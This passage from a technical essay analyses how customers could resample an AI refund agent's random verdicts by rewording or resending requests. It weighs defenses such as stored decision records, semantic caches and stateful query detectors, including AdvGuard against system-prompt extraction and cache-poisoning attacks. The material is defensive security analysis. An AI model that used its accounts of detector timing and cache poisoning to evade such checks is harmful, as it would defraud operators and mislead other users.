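If one rewording in ten produces a new record and each new record has a 40% chance of approval, an attacker whose first attempt is denied needs an average of 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25 more rewordings. Since 40% of attackers succeed on the first attempt, the overall average is 1 + 0.6 × 25 = 16 attempts. The following table assumes that new records have the same approval chance as the original and never run out.

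| Rewordings that give a new record | Close case, mean attempts | Close case, attempts for 95% | Clear case, mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 13 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 62 | 491 |
| 1 in 100 | 151 | 621 | about 4,900 |

Even an extractor that changes its record for one rewording in ten therefore raises the average number of attempts in the close case from 2.5 to 16, while five votes raised it only to 3.2.

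In practice, the number of possible records is limited. If wording can influence only one yes-or-no field, there are two possible records, and at most 1 − 0.6² = 64% of attackers can succeed in the close case. With three such fields, there are eight records, and up to 98% can succeed. An operator should therefore keep the number of fields that require interpretation small. However, a customer who guesses that the reason for the delay matters can reword only that sentence instead of rewording at random. If this changes the record half the time, 5 further rewordings are enough on average.

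Using the same random draw for every request about an order would further limit an attacker's search for an approval, because after a refusal only a record with a higher chance of approval could succeed.

There is little evidence on how often a customer's rewording would change a record. The nearest measurement comes from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver found the two logical versions equivalent for 44.7 to 66.2% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. If customers' rewordings changed the record as often as these round trips changed the logic, an attacker with the close refund would need only about 5 to 7 further rewordings.

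That estimate is probably too pessimistic. A refund message usually states a few facts, while a statute has nested conditions and exceptions. The solver also counted every logical difference, including ones that would rarely affect a decision, and some differences arose in translating the logic back into English. Amrollahi and colleagues raised the share of equivalent rules to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife by having Claude find the faulty step and GPT-5.2 redo it, which took six to eight model calls per repaired rule. But two equivalent translations can still be wrong if both omit the same condition. The rules that no method could repair involved exceptions, compound conditions, thresholds that depend on something else, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. Refund policies also contain many exceptions and thresholds.

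Using several extractors reduces errors, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. ARc wrongly approved 4.8% of invalid answers with a single translation and 1.8% when three translations had to agree, whereas three translators with independent errors would almost never all make the same one. Some of the remaining errors probably came from faulty policy rules, which all three translations share. Comparing the records themselves, as ARc does, is safer than comparing only the solver's verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation reverses a greater-than sign and the solver returns the same verdict as for the correct version, so an operator who compared only verdicts would miss the error.

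In another experiment, which resembles a persistent attack, An and colleagues had a language model revise its rejected answers up to ten times, using the checker's feedback after each attempt. For 14 of the questions, the source documents did not contain the answers, so no revision should have passed. ARc approved an answer to one of these questions, a panel of three AI judges approved answers to nine, and a single judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, approved answers to all 14. This suggests that a decision based on extracted claims resists repeated attempts much better than a model's direct judgment of the text. However, 14 questions is a small sample, and the revisions could change the content as well as the wording.

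### Whether a standard form is neutral

A standard form can treat every wording alike and still favor one verdict. Suppose the operator rewrites all close refund requests in the same style and uses greedy decoding. If that style gives them a 45% chance of approval, the agent denies every one, and if it gives them 55%, the agent approves every one. Whoever chooses the style decides all of these cases, perhaps without realizing it. Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, so even a third-person summary may not be impartial.

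The same standard text can also help one model and hinder another. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet restate mathematical problems, then had Claude and GPT-4o mini translate them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The share of Claude's first attempts that compiled rose from 37.5% with the original texts to 47.2% with the restatements, while GPT-4o mini's share fell from 9.7% to 7.0%. Code that compiles may still have the wrong meaning, and Claude wrote the restatements from formal versions of the problems, which may have made the restatements easier to translate. Even so, an operator who switches models should test the standard form again, ideally on past cases where experienced staff agree on the verdict.

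Fixed fields avoid having to choose a style, but the designer still has to choose which facts count. Remorse is a difficult example. An apology may suggest that the customer misread the deadline in good faith. But apologizing takes almost no effort, and once customers learn that it works, dishonest ones will do it too. There is a good case for leaving it out. Hardship is a stronger reason for an exception, and customers can often prove it. However, a yes-or-no field for hardship treats someone who lost a job the same as someone who lost a job and health insurance. A free-text field for "other circumstances" would restore the detail, but it would also let customers win by rewording what they enter.

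When text doesn't fit its variables, ARc reports it as untranslatable. A refund system could do the same and send the untranslatable part of a message to a human reviewer if it seems relevant. This preserves some flexibility, but customers could add unusual details just to reach a reviewer.

The main argument for fixed fields is that they help people who write less persuasively. Suppose two customers have the same close case, but one's wording has a 60% chance of approval and the other's has a 25% chance. If both accept the first answer, the better writer is 2.4 times as likely to get the refund. Under greedy decoding, the system always approves the better writer and always refuses the other. If both messages produce the same record, the customers get the same verdict, even if neither knows that rewording could help.

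Extraction can also create a new disadvantage. A customer who writes briefly, or in a second language, may leave out the lost job because they don't know it matters. In the central bank's data, missing evidence counts against a security just as an ineligible value does. A refund agent that followed this rule would penalize incomplete messages instead of unpersuasive ones. None of these studies compared extraction errors between skilled and unskilled writers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

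A fairer system would ask every customer about any missing field before deciding. But attackers would learn from the questions which facts matter, so the operator should require proof for the fields that most affect the decision. An employer's letter with a dismissal date is much less open to interpretation than the customer's own account, however well written.

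## Holding to an earlier decision

An operator can rule out a second draw by storing the first verdict as a decision record and returning it whenever the request comes back. With a perfect record, an attacker gets one draw per refund, which succeeds 40% of the time in the close case and 2% in the clear one. Using the best wording in the first message raises these chances to 60% and 10%, but rewording the request afterwards can't improve them.

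### From the first request to the stored verdict

For refunds, a record could work like this:

1. The system reads the order number and looks for a record under it.
2. If it finds none, it reserves one, lets the agent decide and stores the result before replying. The entry holds the facts the agent relied on, any documents, the verdict and its reason, the date and the version of the policy.
3. If it finds one, it compares the facts in the new message with the stored ones. If they match, it returns the stored verdict without running the agent.
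4. If the message adds a relevant fact, the agent decides again on the old and new facts together, and the new verdict replaces the old one.
5. The record expires once the company could no longer grant the refund anyway.

The reservation in step 2 is needed because a script can send six copies of a request within a second. If all six reach the agent before the system has stored a verdict, the customer gets six chances at a favorable verdict instead of one. Step 3 is easiest when the system has already turned each message into fixed fields.

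If records expired early, an attacker could wait for each one to expire and then try again. With records that last 30 days, an attacker requesting the close refund would need 2.5 attempts on average, and so would wait an average of 45 days.

The operator also has to decide which later requests a recorded decision applies to. If the record is tied to the account, an attacker gets another draw with every new account that the operator can't link to the old one. For a 95% chance of approval, the attacker then needs six accounts in the close case and 149 in the clear one. Tying the record to the order avoids this problem, since a request from any account has to give the same order number. But many requests have no order number. When someone asks a chatbot a risky question from a new account, the system has little except the wording to match it to earlier requests.

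A record could also bind everyone with a similar case. Suppose 1,000 customers have the same close case, each with a 40% chance of a $50 refund. With separate records, the company pays about $20,000. A common record treats the customers equally, but the first applicant's draw decides all 1,000 cases, so the company has a 40% chance of paying $50,000 and a 60% chance of paying nothing.

### Matching requests by meaning

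Many companies already reuse answers in this way to save computing costs. A semantic cache stores each question with its answer and returns the answer when a later question means roughly the same. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cache measures the angle between two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity,

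cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It reuses the answer to a stored request k for a new request q if

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

where E is the embedding model and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. As *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) points out, the threshold turns a similarity score into a yes-or-no decision. A lower threshold catches more rewordings but also matches more requests that need different answers. The best setting depends on the material, and *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) advises a higher threshold for some kinds of content than for ordinary prose.

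When the cache fails to recognize a rewording, the attacker gets a new draw. If it misses one rewording in 20, an attacker with the close refund needs 31 attempts on average, and one with the clear refund needs 981. A false match harms someone else by giving them the verdict on a different case. False matches become more likely as the cache grows. If a new request has a 0.01% chance of wrongly matching any given record, it has a 63% chance of wrongly matching at least one of 10,000. A refund system should therefore compare a message only with records for the same order.

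No threshold removes both kinds of error. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which thresholds fail. If a request that needs a different answer is at least as similar to the stored request as a true rewording is, every threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts the other request. This happens often, because an added condition can change the right answer while barely changing the vector. Matching algorithms that use only the vectors can't fully solve the problem, because converting text to a vector can discard the detail that separates the two cases.

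A customer who was refused a refund may return with an employer's letter and send nearly the same message as before, adding only a short sentence about the attachment. A semantic cache could return the old refusal to this customer but sample a new decision for another who had only reworded the original request.

### Protecting a shared cache

A cache that serves many people also has a security problem, because an attacker can write a request that the cache will match to other people's requests, so that those people receive an answer the attacker arranged. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. When a new request matches a stored one, the model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar enough to those tokens. Attackers can choose the wording of their own requests, but they can't control how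 the model starts its answer to someone else's question.

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack with two language models and two embedding models. The check reduced the share of stored malicious answers that reached their targets from 79–95% to 0–4%. It also reduced the share of honest paraphrases for which the cache reused an answer, from 95–100% to 85–93%. A harder variant got through 14% of the time, and an attack designed to get past the check succeeded in 17% of all attempts, though its answers often contradicted themselves.

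Each check took 108.5 milliseconds, or 68.6 with a faster way of drafting the opening. The system runs the check only when it finds a match, and in four estimated workloads it saved 73 to 97% as much computation as an ordinary cache.

LaCache suits questions with stable answers better than close calls because the fresh opening is sampled anew for each request, at least at ordinary temperatures. If approvals and refusals start differently enough for the check to detect, an opening that leans toward approval won't match the stored refusal. The system then answers from scratch, possibly continuing from that same opening, and the attacker again needs only about 2.5 attempts. Greedy decoding would prevent this for exact copies of the request but not for rewordings.

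If approvals and refusals start alike, the stored refusal holds, but the check no longer protects against a planted verdict. Liang and colleagues give two examples of false answers, one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Both had a similarity of about 0.83 to the true answer, above the 0.70 threshold for that pair of models, so both would have passed. "Approved" and "denied" can be just as similar. The formal guarantee covers only malicious answers that differ substantially in meaning from the genuine one.

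Zhang and colleagues instead look for signs of manipulation in the stored request. Their defense searches for text whose removal makes the stored request more similar to the new request, then checks whether that text influenced the stored answer. It blocked 82.0 to 98.2% of malicious entries when set to reject 5% of valid matches, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per match. A refund system can avoid most of this problem by storing the verdict as a field under the order number, where no other customer's message can reach it.

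### How courts end a dispute

Courts have long dealt with people who want another try. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the US Supreme Court restated the rule that a final judgment on the merits prevents the parties from later bringing claims they raised, or could have raised, the first time. Seven groups of customers had lost price-fixing suits against department stores. Five appealed and won after the law changed, while two filed new suits. The Court ruled that the original judgments still bound those two, and added that a judgment is binding even if it may have been wrong.

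The exception for new evidence is narrow. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court reopen a judgment for evidence that the party could not have found in time with reasonable diligence, and Rule 60(c) sets a one-year limit. In *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), the English Court of Appeal set three conditions for new evidence on appeal: it must be evidence the party could not have obtained for the trial with reasonable diligence, it must be likely to have an important influence on the result, and it must appear credible.

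*Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) dealt with the legal equivalent of a second account. An aircraft enthusiast sued for government documents about an old plane and lost, and a friend then requested the same documents and sued. The Supreme Court refused to bind the friend merely because they wanted the same thing. It would bind him if he was acting as the first man's agent, but the side claiming this has to prove it. An operator who links accounts too readily would make the mistake the Court was guarding against, refusing a customer because of what a stranger had asked.

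Other rules keep litigants from choosing their judge. Article 101 of Germany's Basic Law says that no one may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge, so German courts allocate cases by rules fixed in advance. Many American courts assign judges at random. Random assignment alone would let a plaintiff resample by withdrawing a case and refiling it in the hope of a different judge. Under Local Civil Rule 40.5 of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., a refiled case with the same parties and subject counts as related to the first one and normally goes back to the same judge. Under Rule 41(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff who withdraws the same claim a second time by simple notice generally cannot bring it again.

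A court can insist on finality because the parties have had notice, a chance to present evidence, a reasoned judgment and usually a right of appeal. A refund agent's decision, made within seconds of reading one message, deserves less deference than a court's.

### Standing by a choice that could have gone either way

Enforcing a refusal that could as easily have been an approval can seem arbitrary. Philosophers of dynamic choice, who study decisions spread out over time, have asked when it is reasonable to keep to such a choice. They call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, so a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other.

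The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the danger with John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and then just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But together these choices lead to a worse result than staying home, because he has damaged Isaac's trust for nothing.

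A refund agent makes the same mistake if it refuses a close case five times and then approves it. Approving the case immediately and refusing it may be incommensurable, but approving it after six messages is worse than approving it immediately, because the company has paid for six decisions and taught the customer that refusals are negotiable.

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes avoiding such sequences with a policy under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it considers worse than that option. If the refund agent has turned down a prompt approval, it may not choose a late one. It may refuse again, because a refusal isn't worse than a prompt approval. The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it knows what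 choices are coming and plans for them. Such an agent turns down an option only if it can later choose something that isn't worse, so it always has an acceptable choice left.

The policy still works when a refund agent doesn't know how often a customer will return, because the agent can always repeat its refusal. It is also less strict than always repeating the first verdict. If an employer's letter makes approval better justified, a late approval may no longer be worse than the one the agent turned down. But if retries used no resources and harmed nobody, a late approval would be as good as a prompt one, and the policy would allow the agent to change its mind at random. The case for keeping a record therefore depends on the harm retrying does.

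The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a more general idea, resolute choice, which is carrying out a plan one was right to adopt even if another action would now suit one's preferences as well or better. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, applied it to institutions. On the standard theory of rational choice, people treat a rule as only a guideline and drop it whenever they would gain by it. They then miss the benefits that a binding rule would have brought all of them.

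Two difficulties with resolute choice matter less for software than for people. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) observes that a resolute decision depends on information outside the remaining part of the decision tree. A model that sees only the latest message lacks this information, but the record supplies it. The paper also names psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem, since a person may fail to stick to the plan. A program avoids this problem if it returns the stored verdict without consulting the agent.

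The main objection is that deciding to do something doesn't create a reason to do it. Broome makes this argument in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001) and calls it the bootstrapping objection. If a person with no reason for or against an act happens to decide on it, it is implausible that they now ought to do it. The objection implies that a customer who was refused a refund by chance deserves it as much as before the refusal.

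A company can have reason to keep a recorded verdict even if the verdict isn't its own justification. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* interprets McClennen as requiring a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out, because sticking to plans saves resources that matter at both times. The company has reasons to avoid spending resources on repeated decisions and rewarding persistence before anyone asks for a refund, and it still has them when a customer returns. These reasons support a general rule of keeping verdicts, but they don't bear on the merits of a case, and a strong new fact can outweigh them.

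Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects resoluteness as a way for agents with gaps in their preferences to escape exploitation, and argues that fully rational agents have no such gaps. Even if he is right about ideal agents, an operator has to manage a system whose verdicts vary. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman raise a more practical objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan, since it may be enough to stop at some acceptable point. Someone browsing the web instead of writing a memo, for example, can stop at many different moments. The equivalent for refunds would be a limit on the number of decisions. But in the close case a second decision raises the chance of approval from 40% to 64%, so there is hardly any acceptable stopping point after the first decision.

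### When the first verdict is bad

Holding to a recorded decision also preserves mistakes. If the system approves a strong refund request with probability p = 90%, it refuses one in ten customers who have such a case. Nearly all of them would succeed on a second try if the system kept no record of the refusal, but if it holds to the record, they never get the refund.

The agent decides each case only once, so the operator can take more care over that decision. The table compares recording the result of a single run with recording the majority result of five independent runs.

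| Case | Approved for good, single run | Approved for good, five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (p = 90%) | 90% | 99% |
| Close (p = 40%) | 40% | 32% |
| Clear (p = 2%) | 2% | 0.008% |

If the system keeps a record of its decision, an attacker can't repeat the vote, so 32% is their total chance of success in the close case. Wrongful refusals of strong cases fall from 10% to 1%. The five runs take more compute than one, but each repeated message after that takes almost none.

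Customers who still think the verdict is wrong should be able to appeal to a person, but an appeal also gives attackers another chance at approval. If a single run approves a close case 40% of the time, and a reviewer who decides it afresh does the same, an attacker who appeals any refusal has a 64% chance of approval overall. Appeal courts often limit this problem by asking whether the first decision was reasonable instead of what they would have decided themselves. A reviewer who follows that standard will leave most close refusals in place and still overturn those where the customer has a strong case.

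A manipulated approval is harder to repair, because the money is gone and an honest customer in the same position would rightly rely on the company's decision. The operator should reverse approvals only for fraud or an obvious error. The damage stays small if the recorded decision applies to one order, but if it applies to everyone, the company pays every similar request until somebody notices the manipulation.

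### A rule for reopening

A record that never reopened would punish customers for leaving something out, and one that reopened on request would be useless. The legal tests suggest a rule in between:

*The system reopens a refused request if the customer gives a fact that is missing from the record or corrects one in it, the fact could change the verdict under the policy, and the company can check it. The agent then decides on all the facts together, using the same random draw as before. After one reopening, a further one needs a fact that the customer could not have given earlier.*

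The last sentence is needed to stop people from revealing facts one at a time. It is more lenient than the courts' demand for diligence, which would be harsh on customers who have no lawyer and don't know what matters. Suppose a customer has three minor facts that barely change the chance of approval. If each reopening brought a new draw, giving the facts separately would yield four draws in total and an 87% chance of success in the close case. Keeping the same draw removes most of that gain, and the limit on reopenings is for agents whose reasoning makes a shared draw unreliable.

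| Message after a refusal | Result |
|---|---|
| Same facts, more moving language | Refusal stands |
| Employer's letter confirming the dismissal | Reopened |
| "The delay was 2 days, not 12" | Reopened if the company's own data agree |
| Bad weather on the day of the deadline | Refusal stands, unless the policy counts it |
| "I was in the hospital", with no proof | Refusal stands until proof arrives |
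| Forged hospital letter | Reopened if the company doesn't detect the forgery |

Invented facts are the hardest case for the rule. A story without evidence changes nothing, but a forged document can work if it passes the company's checks. Suppose a third of forged letters pass and a letter that passes raises the approval chance to 80%. With a new draw, a refused customer who sends a forged letter succeeds 27% of the time, which raises the overall chance of approval in the close case from 40% to 56%. With the same draw, the overall chance is 53%. If customers could try another story after each failed check, a forger would need fewer than four letters on average. A proven forgery should therefore close the case. A document that the company merely can't confirm should go to a person, because an honest customer's employer may not answer the phone.

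Requiring proof may turn away honest customers, such as someone who missed the deadline while caring for a sick parent and has no way to prove it. For small refunds, an operator could accept a signed statement once per customer, which is less secure but avoids turning these people away.

The system also has to recognize when a fact is new, and a language model may do so inconsistently. If the model mistakes one rewording in 20 for new information and the agent then makes a new draw, the attacker again needs 31 attempts on average. Asking for a document or a changed field leaves much less to the model's judgment.

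Finally, the record may contain sensitive details about a dismissal, an illness or a debt, and the company has to keep it for as long as the refusal should hold. Storing only the fields, the verdict and a note that staff saw the proof would expose less than storing the messages and letters. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which fits the reopening rule. It also gives them a right to erasure in some circumstances, which a customer could try to use to erase a refusal and start over. The regulation makes an exception for data that a company needs to defend itself against legal claims, but whether this covers a minor refund dispute would depend on the case.

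Shared caches can leak information even if nobody reads the records. A stored answer arrives faster than a new one, and Liang and colleagues note that this difference can reveal what other users have asked. LaCache doesn't address this problem, but letting only the holder of the order trigger the record largely avoids it.

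## Watching for near-duplicate queries

When no order number ties a request to a decision record, the operator can still watch for runs of suspiciously similar messages. Security researchers call this stateful detection because it judges each query against earlier ones. The detector stores a compact description of each query, compares every new query with the stored ones, and acts when too many are close matches.

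Monitoring doesn't change the agent's decisions, so most customers who ask once notice nothing. But a detector can't identify an attack until the attacker has repeated the query, and in a close call a few repetitions are usually enough to get the answer the attacker wants.

### Detectors built for image classifiers

The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker tries to alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier usually sends it thousands of slightly different copies and learns from each answer. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for those copies among the queries.

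Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers and is trained to give a rotated or brightened copy numbers close to the original's. For each new image, the detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest earlier images from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it.

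Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections in about 14,700 queries, and the other 6,377 in about 325,000. If the operator closed the account at each detection, the attacker would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts. Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries, which is almost the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison and clears the history after each detection. A customer with the close refund needs only 2.5 attempts on average, so they would usually succeed before the detector had enough queries to compare.

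Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a faster detector that keeps one database for all accounts:

1. Blacklight rounds the image's color values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the values and computes a hash of each window's contents. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes, and that is very hard to turn back into the original values. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, which give 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values.
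3. It keeps the 50 numerically highest hashes as the image's fingerprint. A secret random number goes into every hash, so attackers can't predict which ones it will keep.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes match a single earlier fingerprint.

Blacklight needs only one earlier near-duplicate to match a query. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, though one slower kind took up to about 40. Apart from that kind, it flagged more than 90% of the queries in each attack. Chen and colleagues' detector made one detection per 51 queries, which works out to less than 2%.

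A later version of the *Blacklight* paper (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to text classification. The attacks in that test change a text gradually, so most windows stay the same from one query to the next. A customer who rewrites a whole message is harder to catch. Suppose each hash covers five consecutive words of a 100-word message, which has 96 such windows. Changing one word alters up to five windows, so ten well-spaced changes can alter 50, and fewer than half of the hashes still match. Fingerprints therefore catch resending and light editing. Catching thorough rewording requires an embedding model like those in semantic caches, but such a model can also match requests that differ in a relevant fact.

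### Counting close calls

Boundary detection, which Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, compare with these two methods, doesn't look at similarity at all. It uses the classifier's own uncertainty. A query x is near the decision boundary if

p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. An account that sends many such queries is probably searching for the point at which the label changes. With only two possible verdicts, the condition means that the approval chance is near one half, so boundary detection amounts to counting an account's close calls.

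Lee and colleagues object that the warning may come too late, because an attacker whose queries are near the boundary is already close to success and can switch to another account. In the close refund case, the attacker's queries are near the boundary from the start. In the clear case, no wording has an approval chance above 10%, so a boundary detector might flag none of 149 attempts.

Counting close calls by account can also flag legitimate users. If one late refund request in 20 is a close call, a business that files 200 such requests for its clients will send about ten close calls, more than most attackers need. The operator should count close calls per order or per question instead. Measuring the margin also takes many runs of each request, though a split vote can serve as a rough substitute.

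### Telling a search from a coincidence

A detector that relies on similarity alone can mistake a security camera for an attacker, because the camera sends one nearly identical picture after another. To try to tell the two apart, Lee and colleagues first group similar queries, using random rounding and randomly chosen windows so that attackers can't easily work out which changes would escape notice. Once a group has at least 15 queries, they track the probability of the label that the first image received. During an attack this probability drifts, because each query builds on earlier answers, but for camera pictures it should vary without a pattern. They check for this difference with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones.

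The team ran the method on 100 attack sequences from each of two image collections. It flagged every attack and none of the sequences made up of unrelated images, noisy copies of one image, or camera pictures. Blacklight at its default settings also flagged every attack, but it flagged 96 to 100% of the camera sequences too.

In another test, the team mixed attack queries into a stream of honest ones. The new method had average detection rates of 100% on both image collections, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6%. Default Blacklight had detection rates of 91–97%, with false-positive rates of 31–42%. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives but lowered its detection rate to 54–67%. The paper defines the false-positive rate in one place as the share of honest queries flagged and in another as the share of flags that fell on honest queries, so it is unclear which the 6% measures.

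Attackers who adapt to the detector have evaded earlier systems of this kind.

The drift test would probably not flag most people who retry a close call. Resending the same text doesn't change the chance of approval, and random rewordings change it without a trend, as with the camera. Only an attacker who improves the wording step by step would produce a drift, and a customer who sees only refusals has little information about which rewordings help.

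### AdvGuard

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector for conversations with language models. AdvGuard looks for people who are trying to extract an application's system prompt, which may contain confidential instructions. A question about the model's guidelines is innocent, and so is a request for more precise wording, but a long series of such questions can recover the instructions piece by piece. AdvGuard works in four steps:

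1. A small language model trained on extraction attempts gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. AdvGuard blocks the query if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session if the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors exceeds a threshold. Linked queries form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.
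3. Once a group contains 30 queries, a statistical test for outliers checks whether its score is unusually high.
4. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session. Otherwise it checks again every ten queries.

AdvGuard includes the last step because the score ignores how the links are arranged. A chain of follow-up questions can have the same score as a star, in which many queries are variations on one. AdvGuard redraws the group so that each link becomes a point, and joins two points if their links share a query. This turns a star into a dense cluster but leaves a chain as a chain. A graph convolutional network, which combines the data at each point with the data at neighboring points, learns from labeled examples which patterns go with attacks.

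Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four kinds of attack into five collections of honest queries, with one attack query for every nine honest ones. AdvGuard detected 91 to 100% of the attack queries and flagged up to 3.4% of the honest ones. It took 32.96 milliseconds per query on average and no more than 98.9 milliseconds for 99% of queries.

They also placed AdvGuard between small open models and two automated attacks that adapt to the answers they receive. Without a defense, the attacks recovered the exact system prompt 73 to 95% of the time. With AdvGuard, the attacks recovered the exact prompt at most 1% of the time and text containing the whole prompt 1 to 9% of the time. This is stronger evidence than detection rates on recorded queries, because the attacks could respond to each refusal.

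### What the figures would need for close calls

An operator can't yet apply these results to customers who rephrase a refund request. AdvGuard's risk score would barely help, because a reworded refund request is as harmless as the original. The rest of the system would have to detect the attack from similarity alone.

Telling honest queries from attacks is harder in a refund channel than in the tests. The honest queries in the mixed tests included math problems, sentences from film reviews and general instructions, which have little in common with requests for a system prompt. Customers who write about late refunds all send similar messages. A convincing test would include customers who respond to a refusal by asking for an explanation, correcting a date or attaching a letter, and would show that the detector can tell them from customers who only reword their request.

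The test would also have to count how many attackers obtain an approval, because many can succeed even when recall is high. Suppose a detector misses the first three of an attacker's 300 messages and flags the rest. Its recall is 99%, yet 78% of attackers with the close case get an approval from those first three messages. Finally, the test would have to follow attackers across accounts. AdvGuard examines one session at a time, and Nayan and colleagues exclude collusion between accounts from the attacks they consider.

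### A few attackers among a million sessions

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a share π of sessions are attacks, and that the detector flags a share r of attacks and a share f of honest sessions. The share of flagged sessions that really are attacks is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

With 100 attackers in a million sessions and a false-positive rate of 3.4%, the detector flags about 34,000 honest sessions (0.034 × 999,900). If it also catches all 100 attackers, about one flag in 340 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 5,600 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

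The 3.4% false alarm rate is per query, so the share of honest sessions flagged could be quite different. If each query had an independent 3.4% chance of a false alarm, 16% of honest sessions with five queries would contain at least one. But AdvGuard's false alarms probably cluster in a few long conversations, because after one false alarm it blocks everything that follows, so fewer than 3.4% of sessions might be affected.

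An operator can make a larger share of flags correct by checking only sessions in which the agent has already refused a refund. If there are 10,000 of these and they include all 100 attackers, the same false-alarm rate produces about 340 false alarms, and nearly one flag in four is correct. The rate may well be higher in this group, though, because honest customers who have just been refused behave more like attackers than other customers do.

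Retrying a refund request is also much more common than stealing a system prompt. If 1% of all sessions contained a refund retry, 23% of flags would be correct even without this filter. The harder problem would then be deciding which of these customers did anything wrong.

### How late the flag comes

If a monitor blocks the refund customer after three attempts, the customer has already succeeded with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% in the close case and 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% in the clear one. The table compares this monitor with the other detectors, assuming each detector recognizes every repeat, flags the customer as early as its design allows, and withholds the answer to the flagged query.

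| Detector | Attempts answered before a flag | Close case, already approved | Clear case, already approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 1 | 40% | 2% |
| Monitor that allows three attempts | 3 | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 14 | 99.9% | 25% |
| AdvGuard's link analysis | 29 | over 99.9% | 44% |
| Detector of Chen and colleagues | 50 | over 99.9% | 64% |

Most of these detectors work best against attacks that take hundreds or thousands of queries. For a close call, a detector makes much difference only if it reacts to the first repeat, which means flagging every customer who asks twice as a possible attacker.

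### Responding to a flag

Closing the account is the harshest response, and it does serious harm to an honest user flagged by mistake. If the operator does close accounts, Chen and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting for a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one triggered the detector. Li, Shan and colleagues also consider giving attackers misleading answers. That may be acceptable against someone probing an image classifier, but a company shouldn't give a customer a false verdict on a refund. The team prefers to reject only the flagged queries, which does little harm to an honest user and still stops an image attack if the detector catches nearly all of its queries.

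Rejecting individual queries works less well for close calls, because one missed repeat may be enough to change the outcome. If the detector catches 90% of repeats, one in ten still gets a new decision. The attacker needs 16 attempts on average, the same number as against an extractor that changes its record for one rewording in ten.

Freezing the verdict at the first flag is much stronger. The system then returns the stored refusal to every later request, so each repeat can end in an approval (4%), a new refusal (6%) or a freeze (90%). The chance of an approval before a freeze is 0.04 / 0.94 = 4.3%, and the attacker's overall chance of success is

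0.4 + 0.6 × 0.043 = 42.6%

In the clear case it is 2.2%. So if its flags have lasting effects, the same detector protects nearly as well as a perfect record would. But with a freeze, the system must recognize later requests from the same attacker and let an honest customer lift the freeze by providing a relevant new fact.

A milder defense is to make the customer wait before each repeat, starting at one hour and doubling each time. This allows five attempts in the first day, which gives a 92% chance of success in the close case. In the clear case, an attacker could make only ten attempts in 30 days and would have an 18% chance of success, whereas a script with no delays would be almost certain to succeed. Doubling delays protect clear cases reasonably well, and an honest customer with a new document waits an hour.

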